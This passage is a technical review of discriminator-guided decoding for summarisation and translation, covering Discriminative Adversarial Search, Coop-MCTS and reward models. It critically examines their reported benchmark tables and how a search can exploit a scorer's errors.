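| 5 | 0.5 | 27.51 | 7.24 | 17.54 | 11.22 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 29.18 | 3.14 | 13.77 | 10.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 28.38 | 4.11 | 12.85 | 10.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.26 | 7.11 | 2.19 | 7.98 |

Passing ten candidates to the discriminator worked better than passing five. BLEU-1 rose by 1.67 points, well beyond the reported margin of 0.3, and the summaries were closer to human length. With five candidates, overlap with the human summaries was no better than without a discriminator, although the text was somewhat shorter and less repetitive.

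The effect of α is harder to judge because the paper's tables disagree. One table varies K and another varies α, and the setting K = 10, α = 0.5 belongs in both. Its BLEU-1 is 29.18 in the K table but 27.51 in the α table. The α table also gives it the length, repetition and novelty figures that the K table lists for K = 5. Either someone copied the wrong row, or the whole α comparison used K = 5. Scialom's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, reprints both tables unchanged.

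As a result, it is unclear from the published figures whether raising α from 0.5 to 1 helped or hurt overlap. BLEU-1 rose by 0.9 if the starting point was 27.51 and fell by 0.8 if it was 29.18. The novelty figures are also puzzling, because the generator's shortfall of 11.71 points is larger than the share of new words that the paper reports for human summaries overall, 10.23%. The two numbers must come from different counts or different articles. These discrepancies don't affect the collapse at α = 5, where BLEU-1 is far below every other row.

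### Dead ends or exploited errors

At α = 5, BLEU-1 was 3.4 points lower than without a discriminator, but the excess of repeated sequences almost disappeared and the vocabulary moved closer to that of human summaries.

Scialom and colleagues attribute the fall to dead ends. A heavily weighted discriminator selects tokens to which the generator assigns low probability. The resulting prefix is unlike anything in the generator's training data, so the generator's K most probable continuations may include nothing useful, and beam search cannot revise earlier tokens. This is exposure bias again, but caused by the discriminator. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), a follow-up that also became a chapter of Scialom's thesis, named the problem the "left-to-right curse" and replaced beam search with a tree search that can revise its choices.

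The search can quickly drift towards text that is improbable under the generator. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 if (D₁/D₂)^α is larger than the ratio of candidate 2's generator probability to candidate 1's. When D₁ is 0.99 and D₂ is 0.5, the discriminator can overcome a ratio of about 2 at α = 1, and about 30 at α = 5. Five such choices in a row at α = 5 would produce a prefix about 24 million times less probable than the one the generator would have chosen. Restricting each step to the K most probable candidates does not prevent this, because K applies only to extensions of the surviving prefixes. Once all of those are improbable, the log P term cannot bring back the more probable prefixes that were discarded.

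Another possible explanation, which the paper does not consider, is that the discriminator was wrong about the text that the search found. In that case, the search was exploiting the discriminator's errors, and a larger α made it exploit them more. D would then be high for the finished summaries even though they were bad, whereas in a dead end it would be low, because the discriminator would correctly score all the remaining candidates as poor. Scialom and colleagues published no discriminator scores for their finished summaries, so the evidence is indirect.

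Some of it comes from the same team. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, trained summarisation discriminators on text that a single generator had produced at different temperatures. They then measured the average probability of being human that each discriminator gave to other kinds of text:

| Machine text used in training | Human summaries | Greedy output | Ordinary samples | Random tokens |
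|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Random tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The classifier in the top row is the closest to the DAS discriminator, which was also trained on the generator's preferred outputs. The top-row classifier recognised greedy summaries, but it scored ordinary samples as more human than the human summaries, and strings of random tokens as more human still. Bakhtin and colleagues had found the same weakness with random text. Such a classifier rewards almost any departure from the generator's usual output, good or bad, and a search with a large α favours those departures.

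This also makes the novelty figures less encouraging. A word counts as new if it does not occur in the article, whether it is a good paraphrase or a mistake. When the share of new words rises while overlap with the human summary falls, some of the new words are probably wrong.

Dead ends and exploited discriminator errors can make each other worse. If the discriminator overrates an odd token, it can lead the search to a prefix that the generator cannot continue well. The results of changing only the discriminator suggest that its errors caused a large part of the damage.

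### Retraining on the search's own outputs

The first discriminator had not been trained on summaries written under its own guidance. Scialom and colleagues therefore ran the guided search on training articles, labelled the results "machine", and trained the discriminator further on these and the human summaries. They repeated the process with the updated discriminator. The process converged after one round, which took about 500 minutes, including 300 for the search.

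Suppose the discriminator has learned that repetition is a sign of machine text. The search then avoids repetition, but some of the resulting summaries are nonsensical. In the next round, the discriminator trains on these summaries as examples of machine text. Lack of repetition is then no longer enough for a high score, and the discriminator has to find other differences between human and machine text.

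The trials with the smaller summariser produced these results after retraining:

| K | α | BLEU-1 | Extra length (tokens) | Extra repeated three-word sequences (points) | Shortfall in words not in the article (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 29.70 | 3.05 | 11.26 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 29.81 | 1.42 | 10.45 | 9.82 |
| 10 | 1 | 29.25 | 3.10 | 8.93 | 9.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 27.47 | 3.85 | 5.49 | 6.57 |

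Every figure improved on its frozen counterpart except repetition at α = 5, where the excess grew from 2.19 to 5.49 points, as one would expect if the frozen discriminator had been overvaluing unrepetitive text. BLEU-1 at α = 5 rose from 24.26 to 27.47, close to the 27.70 of the generator alone. The generator, K and α had not changed, so a large α does not inevitably lead to dead ends. They depend on where the discriminator sends the search.

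Retraining the discriminator can undo the search's gains when the generator is fixed. If guided search produced summaries that nobody could tell from human ones, and the discriminator then trained only on these and human summaries, it would learn to output 0.5 for everything. Log D would be the same for every candidate, so the search would return to the generator's original, faulty summaries. A GAN avoids this because its generator has by then absorbed the improvement into its weights. With a fixed generator, the discriminator must keep recognising the old faults to steer the search away from them. Continuing training from the old weights preserves some of that knowledge, but mixing in older examples is safer.

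*ColdGANs* includes a small measurement of this kind of forgetting. The discriminator trained on greedy summaries gave them an average score of 0.17, but it gave 0.26 to greedy summaries from the same generator one epoch earlier. The team responded by drawing 1% of the discriminator's examples from a store of older outputs. Ma and colleagues, who drew half from such a store in 2026, give the example of a model that stops inventing answers and starts refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on that model's latest outputs receives refusals as examples and gradually loses the ability to penalise invented answers. In one of their training runs, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers dropped below chance six times with recent examples alone, and once when older examples were mixed in.

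*Cooper* (2025) found the same contrast between frozen and updated scorers when training a language model on mathematics, although in training the generator's weights change too. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a standard test dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while rewards rose to nearly 1.0. Updating the reward model alongside the generator kept rewards around 0.5, and accuracy finished at 58.05%. The combination of rising rewards and falling accuracy under the fixed model indicates over-optimisation, for which the DAS trials gave only suggestive evidence.

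A frozen discriminator can fail even after careful training. The one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* had trained for two epochs on the generator's own answers and still failed after 300 steps. The researchers also found that the form of the loss matters. Their discriminator compared two answers to the same prompt and learned to score the one from the better source higher, whereas DAS labels each text separately. When they switched to separate labels, their smallest Qwen model's AI-judged score fell from 48.9 to 47.9 on familiar prompts and from 47.9 to 46.4 on others. DAS could have used the same comparison because it had paired summaries for every article.

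Updating the scorer is not a complete remedy either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on errors they share. It recommends tying the evaluator to preferences from outside the loop. In DAS, the professional summaries partly serve this purpose because they remain in the training data in every round.

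### Results on news summaries

For the main test, Scialom and colleagues used K = 10 and α = 1 with UniLM, the summariser of 345 million parameters whose overlong outputs came up earlier. They compared it with and without its two hand-written rules, the length penalty and the ban on repeated three-word sequences:

| System | Extra length (tokens) | Extra repeated three-word sequences (points) | Shortfall in new three-word sequences (points) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
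|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLM with rules | 40.37 | −0.12 | 7.98 | 43.08 | 40.34 | 34.24 |
| UniLM without rules | 45.57 | 6.88 | 7.98 | 42.98 | 40.54 | 34.46 |
| DAS, frozen discriminator | 29.75 | 4.60 | 2.80 | 42.90 | 40.05 | 35.69 |
| DAS, retrained discriminator | 16.81 | 2.40 | 2.59 | 44.05 | 40.58 | 35.94 |

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two summaries share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. With retraining, DAS raised ROUGE-1 by about one point and cut the excess length from 40.37 tokens to 16.81. It also reduced repetition without a rule against it, though such a rule reduced repetition more. DAS summaries copied less from the articles than UniLM's did. Their score for new three-word sequences was 2.59 points below that of professional writers' summaries, while UniLM's was 7.98 points below.

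Without retraining the discriminator, DAS produced summaries that scored slightly worse than UniLM's on ROUGE, with or without the rules. It did better on length, copying and BLEU-1. The case for this simple version is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, which says that even this version improves on the best earlier methods.

The change in length makes the ROUGE gain harder to interpret too. Researchers usually report ROUGE as an F1 score, which combines the share of the reference that the summary covers with the share of the summary that matches the reference. For single words, it equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. If a 61-word reference and a 101-word summary share 35 words, the F1 score is 70/162, or 0.432. Removing 23 words from the summary, including four of the shared ones, raises the score to 62/139, or 0.446, even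 though the summary then covers less of the reference.

In practice, length can have a large effect on ROUGE scores. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a simple baseline that copies the opening words of a sentence as its headline. Copying about 18 words instead of eight raised ROUGE-1 by 4.2 points, four times the gain from DAS. But length does not always change the score. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), one system's CNN/Daily Mail summaries were about 40% longer than another's, yet their ROUGE-1 scores were very similar. That study recommends judging length separately.

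The frozen version of DAS produced summaries over ten tokens shorter than those of UniLM with rules, yet ROUGE-1 did not rise, so shortening alone did not guarantee a better score. The paper does not include a comparison with UniLM summaries cut to the same length, which would have shown how much of the retrained version's gain came from choosing better content.

The choice of K and α may also have held DAS back, because the best values for the smaller summariser used in the trials may not be the best for UniLM. The smaller model's summaries were only about ten tokens too long, but their excess of repeated sequences was three times as large as UniLM's.

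Scialom and colleagues described their ROUGE scores as a new state of the art, but *BART* (2019), a pretrained model published the previous October, had already reached 44.16 on ROUGE-1 and 40.90 on ROUGE-L on the same collection of articles. This does not count against the method itself, since a discriminator could in principle guide BART as well. It does show that a better generator achieved the same improvement in ROUGE without running a second model at every step.

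The researchers also argue that DAS reduces exposure bias, because UniLM's excess repetition grows towards the end of a summary and grows less with DAS. This fits their explanation, but a discriminator that had learned to penalise repetition wherever it occurs would produce the same pattern, since it would remove the most repeats where they are most common.

No human readers rated the summaries. The only evidence is overlap with a single reference and averages of surface features, most of which a discriminator can detect directly. A summary can match human writing in length, repetition and new phrases while getting the facts of the article wrong. More new phrases could mean more errors, because text copied from the article is faithful to it.

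### Moving to Reddit posts

A summariser might be adapted to a new kind of text by training only the discriminator and keeping the generator fixed. Learning to recognise summaries may take only a few examples, far fewer than learning to write them. Scialom and colleagues tested this on TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries added by the posters. These summaries are half as long as the news ones, at 31 tokens, and 37% of their words do not occur in the post. The researchers kept the UniLM generator trained on news and trained only the discriminator on Reddit text.

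On Reddit, a discriminator trained on 1,000 examples, half human-written and half generated, distinguished human from generated summaries correctly 82.5% of the time after a single token, compared with 65% on news, where it had far more training data. The Reddit task was easier because a news summariser writes poor Reddit summaries, which are easy to detect from the start.

| System | Extra length (tokens) | Extra repeated three-word sequences (points) | Shortfall in new words (points) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
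|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLM with rules | 12.11 | −0.19 | 27.16 | 18.66 | 15.49 | 16.91 |
| UniLM without rules | 13.11 | 3.77 | 30.16 | 18.76 | 14.49 | 17.14 |
| DAS, frozen discriminator | 10.76 | 5.05 | 19.68 | 18.19 | 13.30 | 15.41 |
| DAS, retrained discriminator | 2.72 | 1.33 | 19.05 | 19.76 | 14.92 | 17.59 |

The frozen discriminator made the summaries worse by every overlap measure. Compared with UniLM without rules, ROUGE-1 fell by 0.57, ROUGE-L by 1.19 and BLEU-1 by 1.73, and repetition increased. This happened at α = 1, which had seemed safe on news, even though the classifier was better at detecting machine text than the news classifier. Evidently, a discriminator can classify the generator's ordinary output accurately and still guide the search badly. When that output is easy to recognise, the classifier can rely on crude differences, which the search can remove without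 improving the summary.

Retraining reversed the losses, and ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 ended higher than for both versions of UniLM. ROUGE-L was higher than for the version without rules but lower than for the one with them. The researchers suggest that shorter summaries lowered ROUGE-L. They also write that the DAS summaries were 2.72 tokens shorter than the human ones, but the paper defines the difference as human length minus model length, so the printed figure of −2.72 means that the DAS summaries were longer.

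The paper calls this performance comparable to that of the best systems trained on TL;DR, which had three million examples available. The comparison is loose because those systems were scored on a hidden test set, while DAS was scored on 5,000 posts that the researchers set aside. All the ROUGE scores in the table are also low, so the adapted summariser was still far from reproducing what the Reddit authors wrote.

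Retraining the discriminator brought length and repetition close to human levels, but it barely narrowed the gap in new words, whose share was still 19 points lower than in human summaries. UniLM had learned from news to copy most of its words from the source, and DAS can only choose among the ten continuations that UniLM ranks highest. Scialom later called this an intrinsic limitation of the method, because the discriminator can rerank only sequences close to those the generator already favours.

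## What the discriminator gains from seeing the source text

The discriminator in Discriminative Adversarial Search reads the article as well as the summary. To measure what the article contributes, Scialom and colleagues trained a second discriminator that saw only the summary, then compared the two on prefixes of every length.

### Accuracy with and without the article

The discriminator that saw the source article was more accurate than the one that saw only the summary, and its accuracy rose from 65% after one token to 98% after 140. The gap between the two widened over the first 40 tokens and then narrowed. After about 60 tokens, the summary-only discriminator improved quickly. Scialom and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate as the generator writes, so long summaries contain mistakes that are easy to spot without the article.

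Length is another possible explanation, which the paper does not discuss. Human summaries average 61 tokens, and those from the small generator in the team's trials averaged about ten more. A 100-token prefix is therefore more likely to come from a machine, whatever its wording. If, for example, 5% of human summaries and 20% of machine summaries reached that length, a classifier that labeled every 100-token prefix "machine" would be right 80% of the time. The paper gives only average lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown. Comparing human and machine summaries of equal length would remove it.

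If length explains much of the late accuracy, that accuracy is less useful to the search than it looks. At each step, the search compares candidates with the same number of tokens, apart from summaries that have already ended. Length can therefore help determine when to end a summary, but not which word to write next.

### What the source adds to the score

A discriminator that sees only the summary can detect repetition, clumsy grammar and unusual length. It usually needs the article as well to detect wrong facts, irrelevance and copying. For example, "The bank raised interest rates" reads well even if the article reports a cut, and a sentence copied from the article reads well because a journalist wrote it.

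For an ideal discriminator, Bayes' rule splits the score into exactly these two parts:

log [P_h(y | x) / P_g(y | x)] = log [P_h(y) / P_g(y)] + log [P_h(x | y) / P_g(x | y)]

P_h(y) is the probability of summary y among human summaries of all articles, and P_h(x | y) is the probability that x is the article, given that a human wrote y. P_g(y) and P_g(x | y) are the same probabilities for machine summaries. A discriminator that sees only the summary can learn only the first term on the right. Seeing the source adds the second term, which is positive when x is more likely to be the article if a human wrote y than if a machine did.

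A machine that attached human summaries to the wrong articles would produce each summary as often as humans do. The first term would then be zero, and a discriminator that saw only the summary could do no better than guess, while one that also saw the article could easily spot the mismatch. Real summarisers in 2020 had nearly the opposite problem. They repeated themselves and ran on so much that the first term was often enough to identify their output, so a discriminator had little to gain from learning the second.

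### Longer openings and shorter endings

In open-ended writing, the source is the opening passage. Bakhtin and colleagues trained discriminators on Wikipedia passages with openings of different lengths and found that accuracy fell as the opening grew, from its highest with no opening to its lowest with openings of 120 or 140 tokens. The advantage of a large transformer over a small recurrent network grew with the length of the opening.

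This does not mean that context harms a discriminator, because longer openings also left it less text to judge. Every passage had 160 tokens, so a 140-token opening left only 20, while a passage with no opening left all 160. The opening was human-written in both classes, so it could not itself show whether a machine wrote the ending. If each machine-written token adds 0.05 to the log-odds that a machine wrote the ending, then starting from even odds, 20 tokens give a probability of 73% and 160 give more than 99.9%.

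A longer opening also gives the generator more context, which probably makes its ending more convincing. The experiment therefore changed the discriminator's context, the amount of evidence and perhaps the quality of the machine text together. Isolating the effect of the discriminator's context would require keeping the same endings and hiding the opening from one discriminator, as Scialom and colleagues did with the article.

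### Reranking translations with and without the source

Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for translation in *Energy-Based Reranking*, but measured output quality instead of classifier accuracy. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence from a generator and kept the one to which a scorer assigned the lowest energy. One scorer took only the translation as input, and another also took the source sentence. Both used BERT, a pretrained model that uses the context on both sides of each word.

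These scorers learned from BLEU instead of from human and machine labels. In each training step, the researchers took two of the generator's translations of one sentence and compared both with the human translation. The loss was

loss = max(0, 10 × (BLEU_better − BLEU_worse) + E_better − E_worse)

It reaches zero only when the better translation has the lower energy, by a margin that grows with the difference in BLEU. These are the BLEU scores for five of the nine tasks:

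| Task | Beam search | Translation only | Translation only, trained on several languages | Source and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.87 | 35.68 | 35.75 | 37.58 |
| French to English | 31.50 | 33.77 | 33.80 | 35.02 |
| Romanian to English | 33.21 | 34.48 | 34.65 | 37.19 |
| Sinhala to English | 7.10 | 8.62 | 10.29 | 10.47 |
| English to German | 28.83 | 30.82 | – | 30.97 |

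The translation-only scorer beat beam search on all nine tasks, even though it could not check a translation's meaning against the source. This worked because the generator had already processed the source, so most candidates were at least attempted translations of the right sentence, and the scorer mainly had to recognise good English. When the researchers shuffled a few neighbouring words in human translations, it scored the original higher than the shuffled version 87% of the time.

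Without the German source, the discriminator was partly guessing. The researchers examined 400 sentences where its choice differed from the generator's usual output. Its choice was better in half of them and worse in the other half. In about 30% of the sentences, the pronoun was different. In one, "he meant the freedom" became "it meant freedom". The new version is better English, but you need the German sentence to know whether "he" or "it" is correct.

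Adding the source raised BLEU on every task, by between 0.15 and 2.71 points over the basic translation-only scorer. Some of this gain comes from other differences between the two scorers. The translation-only scorer used a frozen English BERT with a small trained output network on top. The source-reading scorer used a multilingual BERT that the researchers had first trained further on pairs of source sentences and translations.

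The Sinhala results suggest that such differences matter. Training the translation-only scorer on several languages at once brought it within 0.2 points of the source-reading scorer. The same change barely helped for German, where the source-reading scorer stayed 1.8 points ahead. But when the researchers trained both German scorers to maximise expected BLEU directly, the source-reading scorer led by only 0.57 points.

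The training labels also had a large effect. A translation-only classifier trained to tell human from machine text, following Deng and colleagues, scored 34.47 BLEU on German. The scorer that learned to rank the generator's own translations reached 35.68. Adding human translations to the ranking pairs made that scorer worse, and when every pair contained one, BLEU fell to 33.75, slightly below beam search. The researchers' explanation is that the generator almost never produces the human translation exactly, so learning to recognise it does little to help choose among the candidates.

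Even with the source, the scorer closed only about 11% of the gap on German between beam search and always choosing the candidate with the highest BLEU, which would have scored 67.54. This upper limit is generous, because it relies on the human translation and rewards chance matches in wording. Average time per sentence rose from 572 milliseconds with beam search to 749 with the translation-only scorer and 836 with the source-reading scorer.

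### Removing the question from a reward model

Reward models now do much of this selection, and their source is the user's prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much they depend on it in mathematics. A generator wrote eight worked solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. The researchers then removed the question from the reward model's input, or replaced it with a different question. This table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four tests:

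| Generator and reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent. The table only partly supports this, because removing the question reduced the gain from selection by between a tenth and two fifths. Supplying a wrong question reduced the gain by more than half in the first row and eliminated it in the others, so the models clearly used the question when it was present.

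A worked solution reveals much of its question. From "Tom had 12 apples and gave away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 7", a reader can reconstruct the problem and check the arithmetic. A summary reveals its article's topic, but a reader can't tell from it whether the article said 5% or 15%. Hiding the source from the discriminator would therefore probably do more harm in summarisation than in maths problems, at least if the discriminator had learned to check facts.

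### Swapping the prompt

Reward models for general conversation usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can widen this gap without using the prompt. Each pair of answers normally appears with only one prompt, so the training data never shows that another prompt would reverse the preference. *RRM* (2024) gives the example that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a model that only counts tokens is right 80% of the time.

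To test for this, Mao and colleagues took the pairs of answers used to train a strong reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and replaced each prompt with others from the data. The gaps between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values. The model still scored the same answers higher, although with the new prompts there was often no longer a reason to prefer them.

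Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Poolwise*. They scored responses under the right prompt and under substitutes, and the right prompt usually scored highest, in 94% to 97% of cases for their main group of reward models. For one model, ArmoRM, a wrong prompt lowered the score by an average of 3.6 standard deviations. When they replaced the real response with a stock reply, the right prompt beat four random ones only about 20% of the time, which is chance.

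Both results can be true, because one concerns the gaps between answers' scores and the other concerns the scores themselves. Suppose a good answer scores 5 and a poor one 3 under their own prompt, but 1 and −1 under an unrelated prompt. Both scores drop by four points, so the model detects the mismatch, but the gap is still two. Reranking depends only on the gap, since all the candidates answer the same prompt. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting that an answer belongs to another question and still rank relevant answers by length or style.

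A more direct test keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt so that a different response is best. *RMGAP* (2026) takes several responses to one request and writes a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the natural choice. If a scorer that ignores the prompt compares two of these responses under both of their prompts, it picks the same response twice, so it is right exactly half the time.

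### Training a scorer to use the source

Showing a scorer the source does not force it to use it, so several teams have changed the training. Mao and colleagues estimate how much of each gap is independent of the prompt. For two answers, they look for the number d that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap − d) = 1/2, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This d is roughly the gap that remains when the prompt varies. Training then focuses on pairs with a small or negative d and postpones the others, because a large d means the model already separates the answers by features such as length.

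On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, this raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for the method in *RRM*, which adds constructed pairs of prompts and responses to the training data. In a separate experiment that chose the best of 32 answers, the length-adjusted win rate also rose, from 35.8% to 44.7%.

Training on examples in which the prompt decides the preference is not enough to make a model use the prompt. Mao and colleagues also copied some training pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer to the prompt, and reversed the preference accordingly. A model could get both versions right only by using the prompt. Ordinary training instead made the model generally favor the answers that people had originally rejected, and average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 52.0% to 46.4%.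 With their method, it was 51.6%.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes an answer during reward-model training if the prompt's intent is hard to recover from it. A small decoder tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the intent from the answer, and a large error counts against the answer. The penalty resembles the second term in the formula above, which also depends on how strongly a text indicates its source. In best-of-n selection, the reward model chose shorter answers and had higher length-adjusted win rates.

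But an answer can clearly match its question and still be wrong. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" obviously answers a question about Australia's capital, and a summary with one false figure can still be matched to the right article. The discriminator in Discriminative Adversarial Search could have compared that figure with the article, but its labels recorded only whether a human or the model wrote the summary, and repetition or length was often enough to tell. Factual consistency even fell in the tree search that the same team tried next. Teaching a discriminator to check facts would probably require pairs of summaries that differ in little besides accuracy, such as a human summary and a copy with one name or number changed.

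## Tree search and a second discriminator as judge

Discriminative Adversarial Search (DAS) can reach a point where every continuation still available to it looks machine-written. In *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), the same team replaced DAS's beam search with a tree search called Coop-MCTS, which explores many continuations before it commits to a word. They also trained a second discriminator that took no part in the search, to test whether the search had made the texts more human-like or had only exploited the first discriminator's errors.

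### A question with no good ending

One of the team's two tasks was question generation, in which the generator receives a Wikipedia paragraph and an answer and writes the question. In one example, the paragraph is about the 2016 American football final and the answer is "Super Bowl". The paragraph uses that name several times, once to explain what the game would have been called under the old Roman numeral system.

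For that passage, the generator started with "What" and, 16 steps later, had produced a partial question about the name of the game "that would have been known as" the Super Bowl. This wording gives away the answer, and no ending can fix it. By this point, all the prefixes that beam search keeps may share the same opening. Reranking complete outputs helps only if the generator has also produced a better question.

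Coop-MCTS dropped the attempt at step 17 and tried "How" as the first word. By step 46 it had reached "How is called the American football game that determines the NFL champion?" The question is ungrammatical, but it fits the answer without revealing it.

### How Coop-MCTS chooses a token

Monte Carlo tree search became well known through programs that play Go. In the version for text, each node of the tree is a prefix and each branch adds one token. To choose a single token, Coop-MCTS runs 50 simulations, each with three steps:

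1. Selection: starting from the current prefix s, follow the branch w with the highest value of the formula below, and repeat until reaching a prefix that the discriminator has not yet scored.
2. Extension: score that prefix with the discriminator, and compute the generator's probabilities for the next token. Nucleus sampling's cutoff removes the improbable tokens, and the rest become new branches.
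3. Backup: for every branch on the path to the new prefix, raise Q to the new score if that is higher than the old value.

The selection formula, known as PUCT, is

Q(s, w) + c × P(w | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, w))

Q(s, w) is the highest discriminator score found so far by following w, and P(w | s) is the generator's probability for w. N(s, w) is the number of visits to w, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all branches from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and 3 worked best among the values from 1 to 4. The first term favours branches that have led to human-looking text, and the second favours probable tokens with few visits.

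Suppose the generator gives "What" a probability of 0.7 and "How" 0.1, and the search has so far tried only "What". If the best score found under "What" is 0.3, then after ten visits "What" has a selection value of 0.90 and "How" has 0.95, so the search switches to "How". If the best score had been 0.9, the search would have switched after 21 visits. The search therefore leaves a poor branch sooner than a good one, but it eventually tries alternatives to both.

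After 50 simulations, the algorithm permanently adds the most visited token to the output and starts again from the longer prefix. In the Super Bowl example, the 46 steps fit within the simulations for the first word, so the search could still replace "What". Doubling the simulations to 100 brought no significant improvement.

Many tree searches set Q to the average score of the explored continuations, but Coop-MCTS uses the maximum. If a prefix scores 0.4 and three of its continuations score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average of all four scores is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.9. The researchers chose the maximum because the discriminator becomes more accurate as a text grows. If a long text looks human, its opening must be acceptable too, but a bad ending does not show that the opening was bad, because a different ending might have worked. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*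 (Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the maximum worked better than the average.

However, taking the maximum preserves the discriminator's overestimates. If the scores of 50 equally good texts have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.22 too high on average, whereas averaging the scores would cancel most of the error. A prefix that scored well when it was two words long also keeps that score even if every continuation turns out badly, and then only the visit counts move the search elsewhere.

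### Checking the gains with a held-out discriminator

The generator and both discriminators were versions of T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters. The guiding discriminator learned to separate human texts from the generator's beam-search outputs. The researchers made the held-out discriminator by further training a copy of the guiding one on outputs from every system in the study. They never used the held-out discriminator in a search or to train a generator.

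The table shows the share of outputs that each discriminator classified as human. The second task is summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles. Stepwise reranking refers to DAS. Whole-output reranking samples complete texts and keeps the one the discriminator scores highest.

| Task and method | Guiding discriminator | Held-out discriminator | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, beam search | 8.6% | 8.4% | – |
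| Summaries, whole-output reranking | 11.6% | 9.8% | 47% |
| Summaries, stepwise reranking | 16.6% | 11.2% | 35% |
| Summaries, tree search | 19.8% | 11.8% | 30% |
| Questions, beam search | 15.2% | 15.0% | – |
| Questions, whole-output reranking | 20.2% | 17.3% | 46% |
| Questions, stepwise reranking | 28.1% | 19.3% | 33% |
| Questions, tree search | 33.5% | 20.6% | 31% |

For summaries, tree search raised the guiding discriminator's score by 11.2 points but the held-out discriminator's score by only 3.4, or 30% as much. On both tasks, the methods that raised the guiding score most kept the smallest share of that gain on the held-out score. One would expect this if a more thorough search finds more of the guiding discriminator's errors.

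The held-out score also rose each time, so this is not over-optimisation in the full sense, but the returns were shrinking. In summarisation, moving from stepwise reranking to tree search added 3.2 points on the guiding discriminator and 0.6 on the held-out one. The 0.6-point gain is hardly more than chance variation, since the scores of another system in the study had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points between training runs.

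The held-out discriminator is stricter because its machine-written training examples include texts from the guided searches, so it has probably learned to recognise any trick that reliably fools the guiding discriminator. But its scores could be biased in either direction. It has the same design as the guiding discriminator and started from its weights, so the two may share weaknesses, which would make the surviving gains look too large. It also trained on outputs from the systems it was scoring, so it may reject texts for harmless patterns that no reader would notice, making the gains look too small.

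The study also does not report how many human summaries the held-out discriminator accepts, so readers cannot tell how far 11.8% is from the rate for human summaries.

Overlap with the reference summaries gives a different ranking. ROUGE-1 was 36.8 with beam search, 38.3 with whole-output reranking, 38.1 with stepwise reranking and 37.0 with tree search. The researchers write that Coop-MCTS obtained the best results by a large margin, but in summarisation this is true only of the discriminator scores. Overlap is also a doubtful standard. In the paper's appendix, which uses 100 articles with eleven human summaries each, human summaries averaged 29.5 when scored against the others, lower than any system's score in the main test.

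### Better organised but less accurate

Three professional English speakers rated 300 summaries on scales from 1 to 5. Consistency is the proportion of facts that agree with the article, and relevance is the balance between important and superfluous information. SelfGAN, in the last two rows, is the same generator after further training on the search's outputs.

| Generator and search | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
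|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, beam search | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Original, tree search | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| SelfGAN, beam search | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SelfGAN, tree search | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

With the original generator, tree search made the summaries better organised and more relevant but less accurate. These three changes were statistically significant, but a drop in fluency was not. With another generator, which the team had trained as a text GAN, tree search also lowered consistency, to 3.4.

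The held-out discriminator's approval rose from 8.4% to 11.8% while the summaries became less faithful to their articles. Both discriminators received the article as input, but they were trained only to distinguish human from machine summaries. A held-out discriminator can therefore help detect when decoding exploits one classifier's particular errors, but not when the goal that both classifiers share is flawed.

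The researchers do not explain the drop in accuracy. One likely cause is that the discriminator favoured summaries that copied less from the article, and a small generator often makes mistakes when it rephrases. The ratings are also a little uncertain, because each rater spent only about five hours on the task. That is one minute per summary if everyone rated all 300, or three minutes if they divided them up, which is little time to check facts against an article of about 800 tokens.

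### Training the generator on the search's outputs

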